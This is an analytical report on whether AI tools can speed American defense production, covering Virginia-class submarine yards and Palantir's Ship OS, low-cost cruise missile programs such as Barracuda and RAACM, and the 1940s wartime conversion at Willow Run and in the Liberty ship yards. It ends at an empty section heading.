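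The valve is closer to what matters, but the two months matter only if a submarine is waiting for it. Yards order slow parts early. In May 2026 the Navy awarded Electric Boat up to $2.4 billion for long-lead material and early manufacturing on the next batch of Virginia-class submarines, before their construction contract (Janes, 2026). A valve that takes 12 months causes no delay if the yard orders it 12 months ahead, but if it then takes 15 months, it can leave a crew unable to work. More predictable deliveries may therefore help the yards more than faster ones, and tracking software is also better suited to improving predictability.

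### One submarine a year instead of two

The Navy has bought two Virginia-class submarines a year for most of the past decade. The yards produced an average of 1.1 a year over the two years to April 2026, according to Congressional Budget Office testimony to Congress, *Challenges Facing the Navy’s and Coast Guard’s Shipbuilding Programs* (Labs 2026). The rate was still 1.1 to 1.2 by October, according to Shephard's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck*. Submarines took five or six years to build in the 2000s and now take nine or ten. The Virginias under construction are on average four years late.

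The yards must also build the Columbia class, which will carry nuclear missiles and has priority. The first Columbia is at least 18 months late, according to *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026), GAO's testimony at the same hearing. The Columbia and Virginia classes use the same workers and floor space. The Navy wants one Columbia and two Virginias a year. *US Navy's 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries* (Willett, 2026) reports that Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programs, aims to reach that rate by 2031, while Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, has said around 2032. To reach that rate, Virginia output would have to rise by roughly 70 to 80% in about five years, while Columbia output rises too.

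Recent deliveries make the build rate look higher than it is, because late boats can finish close together. In June 2025, the yards were doing only enough work to build about one Virginia-class submarine a year, but they delivered two that year, both more than three years late. Two more were due by mid-January 2027, which would make four in 14 months, according to Gossrow (2026), in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*.

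More encouragingly, the hours worked on submarine construction rose from 22 million in 2025 to nearly 29 million in 2026. Hours are an imperfect measure of finished submarines, since some went into Columbias and new workers get less done in an hour than experienced ones. Still, an increase of nearly 7 million hours is large, and if those hours turn into finished work, output should rise over the next few years.

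### Why workers set the pace

Labs thinks workforce problems are probably the biggest reason ships take longer to build, ahead of incomplete designs, late changes and the pandemic. A generation of longtime shipyard workers has retired or soon will. Yards struggle to replace them because, as officials told GAO, a new welder or pipefitter can earn about the same in an easier job. Housing near the yards in the Northeast is also expensive. The government's own yards have a workforce problem too. Caudle told reporters in April, "I can't go out and grow a workforce" (Fabey 2026, *US Navy considers changes at public yards to boost production*).

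Higher pay helps submarine yards recruit and keep workers. One submarine builder told GAO that wage increases had already improved both, and Electric Boat's voluntary attrition has fallen below 10% a year. But some of these workers come from other yards. A yard that builds Coast Guard ships lost several workers in two weeks to a neighboring yard that had raised wages, apparently with the Navy's help.

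Hiring also takes years to pay off because apprenticeships in trades such as pipefitting usually last four or five years. Suppose a share *a* of the workforce leaves each year, everyone is equally likely to leave, and the yard grows by a share *g* each year. The share of workers with at least four years at the yard is then:

experienced share = [(1 − a) / (1 + g)]⁴

| Workers leaving each year | Yard stays the same size | Yard grows 10% a year |
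|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 45% |
| 15% | 52% | 36% |
| 20% | 41% | 28% |

So a yard that expands quickly ends up with a less experienced workforce even if few people leave. Newcomers quit more often than veterans, so the yard keeps more veterans than the table shows but wastes more of its training.

AI could help most here if it made new workers useful sooner. Mike Gallagher, who leads Palantir's defense business, called Ship OS "a software ‘Iron Man’ suit for every shipyard worker". The two pilot results, however, come from planning and reviewing, and don't show how fast a beginner learns to weld. In the yard in the table that loses 10% of its workers a year and grows by 10%, for example, the experienced share would rise from 45% to 67% if AI guidance cut the time to full skill from four years to two. If a trainee does half as much as an experienced worker, the yard's output from the same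 number of people would rise by about 15%. The Navy could test this at fairly low cost by giving the guidance to some crews of new workers and comparing their rework and inspection results with those of other crews.

Welding robots would reduce the number of trained workers a yard needs, but they work best on long, repeated joints in an open workshop, and much of a submarine's piping runs through spaces where a person barely fits. The yard would also have to qualify each robotic process before using it on critical joints. General-purpose robots might eventually reach those spaces, but the yards can't count on them to meet their 2031 targets.

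### Why parts hold up workers

About 70% of the suppliers of critical submarine parts have no competitor, according to Labs. If one of them has production problems, software can warn the yard, but the yard cannot buy the part elsewhere. If a casting is rejected, for instance, the yard may have to wait for it to be poured, machined and inspected again.

The Navy is trying to add production capacity as well as software. The Navy and the defense firm Anduril are investing $6.6 billion in submarine parts, including $3.7 billion from Anduril for a new yard in Maryland (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026, *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*). The total is nearly 15 times the budget of Ship OS. The new yard will also need skilled workers, so it could ease the parts shortage while worsening the labor shortage.

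The Navy also wants to move work out of the two main yards. About 10% of its shipbuilding work now happens at other sites, and the goal is 50%, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Unveils $65.8 Billion Shipbuilding Push to Launch Trump’s Golden Fleet*. Austal, for example, builds and fits out sections of submarines in Alabama, then sends them to Electric Boat by barge. Ideally, Gaucher wants the large sections to arrive complete, so that the main yards only have to join and test them. This makes coordination harder, because a late section can idle the final assembly crew hundreds of miles away, and that is a good reason to use planning software like Ship OS. However, GAO warns that many of the outside suppliers have the same shortages of workers and space as the yards.

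### How a better schedule could still raise output

A crew can start a job only when all the parts for it have arrived. If a job needs 20 parts and each has a 95% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If software raises the chance for each part to 98%, the chance that the crew can start on time rises to about 67%. This assumes that delays are independent, which is too simple because one supplier may make several of the parts. But it shows why improving many deliveries slightly can help more than improving one delivery a lot.

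A missing part can cause rework as well as delay, because crews may skip ahead to other work and then have to remove some of it to install the part. With three weeks' warning, a supervisor can send the crew to another hull, borrow the part from a later boat or press the supplier. The ten-minute schedule could be valuable here after all, because a yard could remake it every morning. If a schedule takes four weeks of a planner's time, the yard can't remake it every time a delivery slips.

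How much output Ship OS adds depends on how much time workers now lose. Suppose they spend 20% of their paid hours waiting for parts, drawings or inspectors (an invented figure). If Ship OS halved the waiting, productive time would rise from 80% to 90% of paid hours, and the same workforce would get 12.5% more done. Output of Virginia-class submarines would rise from 1.15 a year to about 1.3. For scheduling alone to raise it to 2.0, workers would have to be waiting more than 40% of the time today, and the software would have to eliminate all of that waiting. Even if the yards are badly run, Ship OS would probably close only part of the gap, and a bottleneck elsewhere, such as too few people to test finished pipes, would shrink the gain further.

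AI could even slow construction if the Navy used it to make design changes more easily. Workers get faster by repeating the same job on each boat, and every change loses some of that learning. Gaucher has ordered "pencils down" on changes to the Virginia class unless safety or a critical operational need requires them, and he must personally approve the exceptions. If AI can redraw a compartment overnight, changes become easier to request, but the pipefitters still have to learn the new layout.

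AI could contribute more to the design of the next attack submarine, the SSN(X). The Navy is exploring the use of AI to design the class and expects to start buying boats in 2040, according to Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)*. At today's pace of construction, a boat bought in 2040 would arrive around 2050. Finishing the design sooner with AI could bring both dates forward, but the yards would then have to start a new class while still behind on two earlier ones. AI might help more by producing a design that takes fewer hours to build, for instance one with fewer bends in its pipes. The Navy says it wants the new class to be easier to produce.

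### Repairing the submarines it already has

The Navy may gain more usable submarines from better planning of repairs than from better planning of construction. In April 2026, 33% of its 48 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it, compared with a goal of 20%. Meeting the goal would free about six boats, more than the yards build in five years at the current rate. Repairs also take months or a few years, compared with nine years for construction, so any benefit from software should appear sooner.

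Total days of maintenance delay fell from 1,400 in fiscal year 2024 to 800 in 2025 and 500 in 2026. The 900-day reduction is roughly equal to having two and a half more submarines available for a year. The evidence that AI caused this improvement is weak. Every attack submarine under repair at Portsmouth, a pilot site, is now on or ahead of schedule, but so is every one at Pearl Harbor, which the Navy did not name as a pilot site. Some of the schedules are also revised ones that already allow for earlier delays. Two-thirds of the improvement came before fiscal year 2026, and the Navy announced the Ship OS contract only in December 2025.

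Gaucher's plainer explanation was that the Navy had spent three years stockpiling spare parts. A repair crew that already has a spare part doesn't need a forecast of when one will arrive.

It will be hard to separate these effects later unless the Navy keeps better records. The Pentagon has invested more than $10 billion in submarine suppliers and yards since fiscal year 2018. GAO examined the files of the 15 most expensive projects and found that only a few recorded the starting point, the expected result and progress toward it. Ship OS could do better because Palantir's pay depends on measured results, but only if the Navy chooses the right results to measure. Planning hours saved would be easy to count but a poor measure of progress on submarines. Better measures would be the number of parts delivered on the promised day or the hours that crews spend waiting.

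### AI for acquisition paperwork

On the day the Navy announced Ship OS, the Pentagon gave its staff access to GenAI.mil, a secure website with a version of Google's Gemini model. Employees can use it for sensitive but unclassified documents, which should cover a lot of routine contracting. Because it runs on an unclassified network, they can't use it for work on the classified parts of a nuclear submarine. The Pentagon has not published any measurement of how much the tool speeds up contracting.

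The submarine program seems to have sped up its paperwork largely by reducing the amount of it. Gaucher ordered a 75% cut in the time it takes to certify a vendor, and in some areas the Navy has achieved a 60% cut. Suppliers that used to receive hundreds of separate contracts for the same items now get a handful. The Navy also signed 11 agreements in the past year under a more flexible legal authority that gets money to suppliers faster than ordinary contracts do. AI could have drafted the hundreds of contracts quickly, but each supplier would still have had to track and manage them.

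AI looks more useful for finding out what the government has already bought. When GAO asked the Navy for a list of its investments in the submarine industry, the Navy took several months to produce one, partly because the records were in different systems. Officials could not supply any performance measures for one $200 million project because a shipbuilder was managing it. An AI agent with access to all the systems could probably have compiled the list of investments in a day.

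## Low-cost cruise missiles: weapons designed to be built quickly

The Patriot interceptor has a motor that takes 30 months and a seeker that only one plant makes, because its designers cared most about performance. AI scheduling can't undo that choice. In 2026 the Pentagon made plans to buy tens of thousands of cruise missiles designed around parts that factories could supply quickly. These missiles are the best evidence so far that lead times can fall a lot, though most of the promised missiles have not been delivered yet.

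A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless jet with a warhead. The new low-cost missiles belong to two programs, both based on framework agreements. The quantities come from CSIS, and the conditions come from two Department of War announcements.

| | Ground-launched program | Air-launched program |
|---|---|---|
| Official name | Low-Cost Containerized Missiles | Family of Affordable Mass Missiles |
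| Agreements announced | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| Firms | Anduril, CoAspire, Leidos, Zone 5 | Anduril, CoAspire, Zone 5 |
| Quantity | About 10,000 by the start of 2030 | Over 27,000 requested over five years |
| Needed before full production contracts | A military assessment of test missiles | Testing, qualification, a competition and money from Congress |

The Air Force wants 1,000 of the air-launched missiles in 2027 and more than 5,000 in 2028. By fiscal year 2031 it expects to buy 7,990 a year, according to DefenseScoop's *Wilsbach*. Most of the money for the 2027 missiles depends on a reconciliation bill, as does most of the Patriot order.

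### One year instead of 34 months

Anduril agreed in May 2026 to supply at least 1,000 ground-launched Barracuda-500M missiles a year for three years, with deliveries starting in the first half of 2027. For the Tomahawk, the Navy's standard long-range cruise missile, budget documents project 34 months from contract to first delivery. The first Barracudas should therefore arrive in roughly a third of that time.

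This comparison somewhat overstates the Barracuda's speed advantage. The Barracuda's lead time runs from a framework agreement to a date that Anduril has promised but not yet met. The Tomahawk's 34 months probably include a long wait behind earlier orders, as the Patriot's lead time does. Raytheon is now raising Tomahawk output under a seven-year, $22.9 billion contract, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Raytheon delivers 10,000th Tomahawk to U.S. Navy* (2026). A new missile starts without a backlog but could develop one if orders exceed what its suppliers can produce.

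The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* traces the Barracuda to a program for cheap test vehicles, which gave contracts to four firms in April 2024. That September, Anduril flew a version dropped from a cargo pallet. If deliveries begin on time, the missile will have taken about three years from first contract to first delivery, compared with over 12 years for the average major program.

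### How the Barracuda-500M saves time

Crews load up to 16 Barracuda-500M missiles into a launcher inside a standard 20-foot shipping container, and a truck takes it to the launch site. An operator picks the targets. A small rocket booster launches each missile, and then a jet engine takes over. At its top speed of about 500 knots, the missile would take about an hour to cover its advertised range of 500 nautical miles. It carries 100 pounds of payload and reportedly costs around $200,000, according to Forecast International's *Barracuda-500M Affordable Cruise Missiles at Scale* (2026).

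Anduril described how it builds the missile in an announcement carried by ASDNews (2026). Several of its choices remove a wait that held up the older weapons:

- Commercial components: about 70% of the components are goods that other industries already buy. Anduril can order them from stock or from a running line, and a commercial supplier doesn't have to restart production for a military order.
- Ordinary tools: workers assemble a missile in 30 hours with ten common hand tools. The company doesn't have to wait for special assembly tooling, and it can train new workers quickly.
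- Shared parts: more than 90% of parts are common to all Barracuda variants, according to Overt Defense's *Anduril Successfully Tests Prototype Surface-Launched Barracuda-500 Missile* (2025). A factory can move parts from a version that nobody is ordering to one that sells.
- Several suppliers: for the other 30% of components, Anduril has multiple vendors offering competing designs that fit the same connections.
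- Modest performance: a slower missile with a small warhead can use a smaller engine and cheaper materials, and engineers need less precision to make it work.

Having more than one supplier for each part can greatly reduce the risk of a shortage. Suppose a missile has ten special parts, and each supplier has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. With one supplier per part, the chance of a year without any failure is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With two independent suppliers per part, a part runs out only if both fail, and the chance that no part runs out is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. The benefit shrinks if both suppliers buy from the same firm further down the supply chain, which was Kubasik's objection to new rocket motor makers.

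Assembling 1,000 missiles at 30 hours each takes 30,000 hours of work, which about 17 people could do in a year. Even 8,000 missiles a year would need only about 130 assemblers. Replacing them all with robots would hardly change the delivery date, because getting the parts takes far longer than assembling them.

The 70% figure is less reassuring because Anduril doesn't say whether it counts parts by number, weight or cost. The engine, seeker and warhead may all be in the other 30%, so any of them could still limit production.

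### RAACM: 16 weeks to first flight

Supporters of AI-driven weapon design often think of CoAspire's Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile (RAACM), which reportedly went from concept to flight test in 16 weeks with the help of AI and 3D printing.

The claim seems to have started with a press release from Divergent (2025), the California company that made the missile's structure. Its headline gives 16 weeks from "clean sheet" to first flight. According to the release, the plan was to have the first fuselages, wings and fins within 10 weeks and complete test missiles in ground testing within 14. The release confirms that the first hardware arrived in week 10, but doesn't give the start date or the flight date. Later accounts confused some of these details. For example, 3D Printing Industry reported that the flight test itself took place within 14 weeks.

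The 16-week figure is plausible. In Naval News' *CoAspire Tests RAACM Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile*, CoAspire's chief executive, Doug Denneny, said an A-4 jet had carried the missile on a flight test in March 2025. Sixteen weeks earlier was November or early December 2024, about when the Air Force awarded CoAspire its contract. But according to TWZ's *Rusty Dagger Low-Cost Cruise Missile Hits Its Target*, the Air Force had issued its first public notice for such a missile in January 2024, 14 months before the flight. Divergent also worked from what it calls CoAspire's "unique cruise missile design", so it did not start entirely from scratch.

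It's hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI. The release mentions "AI-driven design" once, as a feature of Divergent's production system, but doesn't specify what AI did or how much time it saved. Divergent contributed the structure, not the engine, guidance system or warhead. The table separates the likely causes.

| Cause | What it contributed | Evidence of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Unspecified help with the design of the structure | None given |
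| Other design software | Fitted in more fuel, checked strength, generated instructions for the machines | None given separately |
| 3D printing and robotic assembly | Made fuselages, wings and fins without waiting for special tooling | First hardware in week 10 |
| Simpler requirements | A 500-pound-class missile that fits aircraft already able to carry a common guided bomb | Similar missiles also flew within months |

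The last row has the best support. Brigadier General Robert Lyons, who manages the Air Force's weapons programs, told senators that three of its cheap-missile efforts went from contract to flying prototypes in four to seven months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Going Fast to Develop ‘New Class’ of Low-Cost Munitions* attributes the pace to streamlined buying and faster testing. If RAACM was the four-month case, the slowest of the three took about three months longer, so Divergent's advantage over the others was at most roughly three months. Some of the others may have used similar tools. Lockheed Martin's *The CMMT Fast Track to Flight* reports that the company needed ten months to get from initial concept to a first flight of its own cheap missile, in a version without an engine.

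Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone for testing flight technology, is a clearer example of what AI can do. Its designers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, used AI tools to shape the inside, place the sensors and power equipment, and improve its resistance to heat and stress. They then printed the fuselage as seven nested pieces, which saved a lot of printing time, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. The work took five months, but Aires Tide is a prototype, and Sandia does not have to make thousands of them.

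Printing shortens the wait for the first missile more than the wait for the thousandth. A conventional factory waits months for molds and fixtures, then makes each part quickly. A printer can start at once but may need many hours for every part. As an invented example, suppose one missile's structure takes 40 hours to print and a printer runs 6,000 hours a year. Each printer then supports 150 missiles a year, so making 5,000 a year would take 34 printers. A manufacturer could buy more printers, but they also take time to order and deliver.

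### LUCAS: 18 months by copying

According to CSIS, the LUCAS strike drone took 18 months to develop. It has a range of 500 miles, and 18 of them cost as much as one $1 million missile. Admiral Brad Cooper told senators in May 2026 that it had "flipped the cost curve" by making Iran use up better weapons against it. The Pentagon has not released a full assessment of how the drone performed.

Its makers saved time by copying Iran's Shahed-136. Iran and Russia had already used thousands of these drones, so the makers knew that a slow, propeller-driven drone with that shape and layout would fly far enough and be cheap enough. Most of the time saved came from starting with a simple design that worked, but AI could help engineers copy a captured weapon faster by working out how its parts were made and finding American substitutes.

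### What had arrived by late 2026

Ukraine has received some of the first missiles. RAACM and Zone 5's Rusty Dagger both come from an Air Force program to arm Ukraine, which planned to deliver ten trial missiles in October 2025 and 840 more in October 2026, according to Militarnyi's *MiG-29 and F-16 Interoperable*. Trevithick's *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years* (2026) reports that Zone 5 had begun deliveries by July 2026. In November Russia's defense ministry said it had intercepted Rusty Daggers, according to the Russian site Блокнот's *Украина впервые ударила по РФ новыми дальнобойными и дешёвыми ракетами США* (2026). Neither side has shown that all 840 arrived.

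The plan for 840 missiles was realistic. Kyiv Post's *US Successfully Tests Ukraine-Bound ERAM Missile as Deliveries Near* reports that the Pentagon expected to make about 1,000 missiles in two years, or 42 a month. At that rate 840 missiles take 20 months, and production reportedly began in the spring of 2025, about 18 months before the due date. (Lyons's account puts the start of production 14 months after the first contract, which is hard to reconcile with a spring 2025 start if the contracts came in late 2024.) But quick development did not by itself produce a high production rate. Washington has approved the sale of 3,350 missiles to Ukraine, which would take more than six and a half years to make at 42 a month.

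In November, the Air Force sought more capacity by asking firms whether they could mass-produce the missile, and it wanted more than 1,000 (Peck, 2026, *US Air Force asks industry for new cruise missile for Ukraine*). The first deliveries would be due three months after a contract (УНН, 2026, *США готовят для Украины более 1000 новых крылатых ракет ERAM*). A firm whose production line is already running might meet that deadline, but a newcomer would probably need most of the three months just to get its parts.

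Leidos's small cruise missile, the AGM-190A Havoc Spear, had a slower start. US Special Operations Command signed a development agreement with the company in 2022, and an AC-130 gunship fired two of the missiles at targets in Africa in spring 2026. Officers called the missile accurate and reliable, but two successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a missile that works 70% of the time would succeed twice in a row about half the time.

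Leidos says it could make up to 15,000 such missiles a year in Alabama (Harper, 2026, *AFSOC gunship launches new Havoc Spear cruise missiles at targets in Africa*). The command's first delivery order was for about 45, at around $600,000 each, and it expected them "next fall", more than a year after the order. Leidos is aiming for a price between the mid-$200,000s and $350,000 at full production. That lower price depends on large orders, which the military may hesitate to place until the price falls and it has more test results.

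The two big American programs were still mostly at the testing stage. The Pentagon planned to start buying test missiles from all four firms in the ground-launched program in June 2026. Anduril had flown dozens of Barracuda tests by July, including some against targets, but had not yet flown the version carried under a fighter's wing. In September the missile passed a four-day Air Force test of whether its software and connections follow a common standard, according to Satam (2026), *AFRL Certifies Anduril’s Barracuda-M as Open Systems Architecture Compliant*. Meeting the standard will make it easier to swap in parts from another vendor, but it doesn't show that the missile can get past air defenses. The Air Force expected production of its air-launched missiles to begin in the fall, with the first ones going to integration and flight tests.

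Anduril's forecasts of its production capacity have been much higher than its orders. An executive told Defense Daily that the company could reach a rate of 5,000 Barracuda-500s a year by the end of 2026, with 2,000 from its California plant and the rest from a new plant in Ohio. In May 2026 the company spoke of "high single-digit thousands" by the end of the year. The agreement with the Army calls for 1,000 a year.

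### Engines, seekers, warheads and boosters

If Congress funds both programs in full, they would need more than 8,000 small jet engines in 2028 alone, with over 5,000 for the air-launched missiles and about 3,300 for the ground-launched ones. Although each engine flies only once, its turbine must survive great heat while spinning tens of thousands of times a minute, so a maker can't hand the job to just any machine shop. The Air Force's budget papers show that it is still prototyping "affordable and highly manufacturable" engines, along with seekers, warheads and fuzes, which suggests that it doesn't consider the engine supply settled.

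Seekers are a problem mainly for missiles that must hit moving ships or find a target without satellite navigation. A missile aimed at a fixed building needs less guidance equipment, so looser targeting requirements can shorten the parts list.

The amount of explosive needed looks manageable. If half of each 100-pound payload were explosive, 8,000 Barracudas a year would need 400,000 pounds. An M795 artillery shell holds about 24 pounds of TNT, so this would fill about 17,000 shells, or about two weeks of American shell production at the March 2026 rate. However, missile warheads often use explosives other than TNT, and manufacturers also have to fill the warheads and make the fuzes.

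The ground-launched missiles also need rocket boosters, so they compete with the Patriot for rocket motors. Anduril has spent $75 million of its own money and $58 million from the government on a motor plant in Mississippi. It has also designed the booster to use motors from different American or allied makers. The air-launched missiles don't need boosters because the aircraft gives them their height and speed.

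### Can cheap missiles replace costly ones?

Zone 5's chief executive, Thomas Akers, promises thousands of weapons a year "without sacrificing exquisite performance". But Denneny of CoAspire acknowledged to Naval News that some missiles would be lost on the way, though he said the rest would still be useful. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the head of the Air Force, thinks even the losses are useful, because an enemy will use up its best defenses on them and some missiles will eventually get through.

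The answer depends on what a commander wants to destroy. The table compares a Barracuda with a larger missile like the JASSM, which costs over $1 million according to 3D ADEPT and has a warhead of about 1,000 pounds. The table's figures for the share of missiles that get through are invented.

| | Cheap missile | Costly missile |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Warhead | 100 pounds | 1,000 pounds |
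| Share that gets through | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per missile that arrives | $400,000 | $1.1 million |
| Cost per pound of warhead that arrives | $4,000 | $1,100 |

The cheap missile is much better value against radars, parked aircraft or fuel trucks, where 100 pounds of explosive is enough. It would still be better value if only one in five got through. The costly missile is better suited to a bridge or a bunker, because it delivers explosive at about a quarter of the price per pound, and even ten small hits may not do the damage of one large one. Cheap missiles that take up as much space as costly ones also use up scarce flights, since an aircraft can carry only so many.

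Most analysts therefore see the new missiles as a supplement to expensive ones. *10,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Three Years Procurement Plan Laid Out* (TWZ, 2026) describes a "high-low" mix in which the expensive missiles are still used against the hardest targets. *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) reports that experts also doubted cheap weapons would quickly replenish the stockpiles drained by the Iran war. Even a thousand Barracudas could not replace one Patriot interceptor, because they can't stop a ballistic missile.

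The Pentagon is trying the same approach with interceptors. The Army wants one for under $1 million and planned a first live firing for the fall of 2026, only months after its request to industry. Interceptors are a harder test of the approach than strike missiles, because the speed and accuracy they need depend on the incoming missile, while the buyer of a strike missile can choose easier targets.

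### Designing around the slow part

The missiles suggest a better use for AI than drawing the same weapon faster. If a firm orders all the parts at once, the lead time of its first missile is roughly:

lead time = longest wait for any part + assembly and checks

Suppose a missile's engine takes 14 months to arrive, the seeker 12, the warhead 9 and the airframe 8. An AI that halves the airframe's time doesn't shorten the total. Choosing an engine that arrives in 8 months saves only two months, because the seeker is then the slowest part. To save five months, designers must change both the engine and the seeker, which leaves the warhead as the slowest part. Each change affects weight, fuel and range, so designers have to consider them together.

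Choosing a missile's parts is a search problem. With five options for each of 12 parts, there are about 244 million possible designs. Engineers can't examine them all, but software could discard most of them with simple rules, estimate the range of the rest with a fast AI model that imitates a simulation, and rank those designs by delivery date. Nobody has published a result like this for a real missile. Divergent's software worked on fuel space, strength and cost, and Anduril doesn't credit AI with making the Barracuda easy to build.

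AI could also help engineers replace a slow process. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, is working on a small automated rocket factory that prints the propellant, hardens it as it prints, and builds the case around it. If the factory works, it would eliminate the need for casting tools and a separate hardening step. The motors would still need test firings, and they would be easier to use in a new missile than in an old one.

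To design missiles well for quick production, an AI would need to know how long each supplier actually takes to deliver, which the Pentagon often doesn't know. It would also need a customer willing to accept less capability. The Barracuda's designers could save time partly because the Army accepted a 100-pound payload. If the Army had insisted on 1,000 pounds, there would have been far fewer designs that could be built quickly.

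## The American conversion to war production, 1940 to 1944

In the Second World War the United States turned civilian factories over to weapons production, a much bigger step than building weapons with parts that civilian industries already buy, as with the Barracuda missile. American factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. The conversion is the best-known case of a whole economy rearming, and some forecasters of robot production use it as a benchmark.

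Even so, it took more than three years. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study for a Washington think tank, gives the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1938 | Allied governments order five times as many American aircraft as the US government does |
| June 1940 | The Army adopts a $6 billion program of weapons and new factories |
| End of 1940 | Construction has begun on 22 munitions plants |
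| December 1941 | The US enters the war with 57% of the War Department's new plant construction complete |
| February 1942 | The government ends civilian car production |
| Summer 1942 | The main phase of plant construction ends |
| Late 1943 into 1944 | Output of most munitions peaks |

Planners had expected mobilization to take 18 months. Output peaked in the fall of 1943, more than three years after the June 1940 program, though Hacker gives the interval as "more than two and a half years". Britain and France had ordered American aircraft before that program. Their orders took about two years to fill, so few of the aircraft arrived before Germany attacked in May 1940, but the orders got American factories started while US demand was low.

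Most of the growth came from adding people and buildings. Airframe companies employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943, according to *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024). The floor space of aircraft engine factories grew from 1.7 million to 75 million square feet.

The American government chose to prioritize building new plants over increasing output at existing ones. Germany and Japan did the opposite, which gave them more weapons early and fewer later. The American choice caused shortages in 1942. For the invasion of North Africa that November, planners had to choose between a smaller, fully equipped force and a larger one with half its equipment, and they chose the larger.

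### Willow Run

In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the California company that had designed the B-24 bomber. He spent that night in his hotel room working out how to build it faster, and by morning had sketched a mile-long factory that could finish one bomber an hour. In his memoir, quoted in Strategos' *Willow Run*, he calls the sketch "the true outline" of the plant Ford went on to build.

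After the layout, which took one night, reaching the peak rate took another 39 months. Ford broke ground at Willow Run, Michigan, in April 1941. The plant completed its first bomber in September or October 1942 (accounts differ) and had assembled only 56 by the end of that year, according to Assembly Magazine. Output peaked in April 1944 at 428 bombers in a month, or one every 101 minutes around the clock. The famous rate of one an hour is about right for working time alone, for example if the plant ran two nine-hour shifts on 25 days of the month.

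Tooling was the first problem. Nine hundred people worked day and night to design it, and the B-24 bomber needed more than 30,000 dies, the shaped metal blocks that stamp parts out of sheet metal. Eight or nine new car models would need the same number. Dies suit a product that stays the same for a long time, but the Army kept changing the B-24 in response to combat reports. When Senator Harry Truman visited the plant while investigating waste in war production, Ford's managers blamed these changes for the delays. Truman was unimpressed, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

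The Army eventually let the assembly line run and made many of the design changes afterward, at separate modification centers. This kept the production rate up but added a step before the bombers could be used in combat. Most bombers of the first model that Ford built were obsolete by the time they left the plant, and they went to training units.

Ford also struggled to keep workers. The plant was nearly an hour's drive from Detroit, and the government was rationing gasoline and tires. In one month Ford hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. Housing near the plant for some 15,000 people did not open until 1943. Women, whom Henry Ford had at first refused to hire, eventually made up about 35% of the workforce.

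General Motors started faster by using existing buildings. In January 1942 it set up a division to make Navy aircraft in five East Coast plants that could no longer make cars or car parts, and it finished its first fighter that September. It was faster partly because a single-engine fighter is much simpler than a four-engine bomber, and Grumman, which designed the fighter, was already producing it. General Motors also didn't have to put up a mile-long building or find tens of thousands of workers in the countryside.

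### Liberty ships and the learning curve

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo ship based on a British design. It had an old-fashioned steam engine because the makers of turbines and gears were busy with warships. Like the Barracuda's designers, its designers accepted a slower product to avoid using a scarce part. The first ship took 244 days from the start of construction to delivery in December 1941, and the average later fell to about six weeks. In November 1942 one yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, but that was a publicity stunt that relied on sections prepared in advance.

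Shipyards welded large sections together on the ground and then lifted them into place. Many crews could work on the same ship at once, so building time fell more than labor did.

The labor per ship fell as well, in a pattern called the learning curve: each doubling of the total number built reduces the hours per unit by a roughly constant percentage. If r is the share saved at each doubling, then:

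hours for ship n = hours for the first ship × (1 − r)^(log₂ n)

Here log₂ n is the number of doublings from 1 to n. A wartime study of American shipyards found values of r between 12% and 24%. Suppose the first ship takes a million hours and r is 15%. The second ship then takes 850,000 hours, the fourth about 720,000, and the 64th, after six doublings, about 377,000. The next 15% saving comes only with the 128th ship. Yards that build one or two submarines a year go through very few doublings.

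Only part of this improvement came from learning. In 2001 the economist Peter Thompson found from the yards' records that they had kept adding cranes, welding equipment and other capital, which earlier researchers had not properly counted. Counting it cut the estimated effect of learning by about half. In the example above, learning alone would bring the 64th ship down to about 614,000 hours instead of 377,000. Thompson also found that some of the speed came at the expense of quality. Hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two.

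This matters for AI because software can pass on experience but can't supply equipment such as cranes. Suppose AI training let a new yard start as if it had already built four ships. Its first ship would take 31% fewer hours, but its 64th would take only about 1% fewer, because by then the yard would have plenty of experience of its own. If AI instead helped crews learn more from each ship, so that r rose from 15% to 20%, the 64th ship would take about 30% fewer hours. AI that finds new improvements throughout a production run would therefore be worth more than AI that only teaches beginners what others already know.

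### What set the pace

Machine tools were probably the most important early bottleneck. Factories needed these lathes, milling machines and grinders to cut the metal for engines, guns, dies and more machine tools. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, singles out tooling as a serious problem that could cause damaging delays for any firm making an unfamiliar weapon. In 1939, around 80% of the machine tools in the Army's own arsenals were more than 18 years old.

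American production of machine tools rose about sixfold between 1939 and 1942. It then fell in 1943, while weapons output was still climbing, because most of the new factories had their equipment by then. Machine-tool orders would have been a reasonable way to predict peak weapons output a year ahead.

Materials were the next constraint. Many new munitions plants ran well below capacity because they lacked copper. Prewar planners had estimated that equipping an army of four million for two years would take 25,000 tons of copper, but the real figure was almost ten million tons. Frequent changes to orders made things worse. The acting head of Army ordnance complained that the program for most items had changed at least seven times in 15 months.

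### Idle plants, existing designs and early preparation

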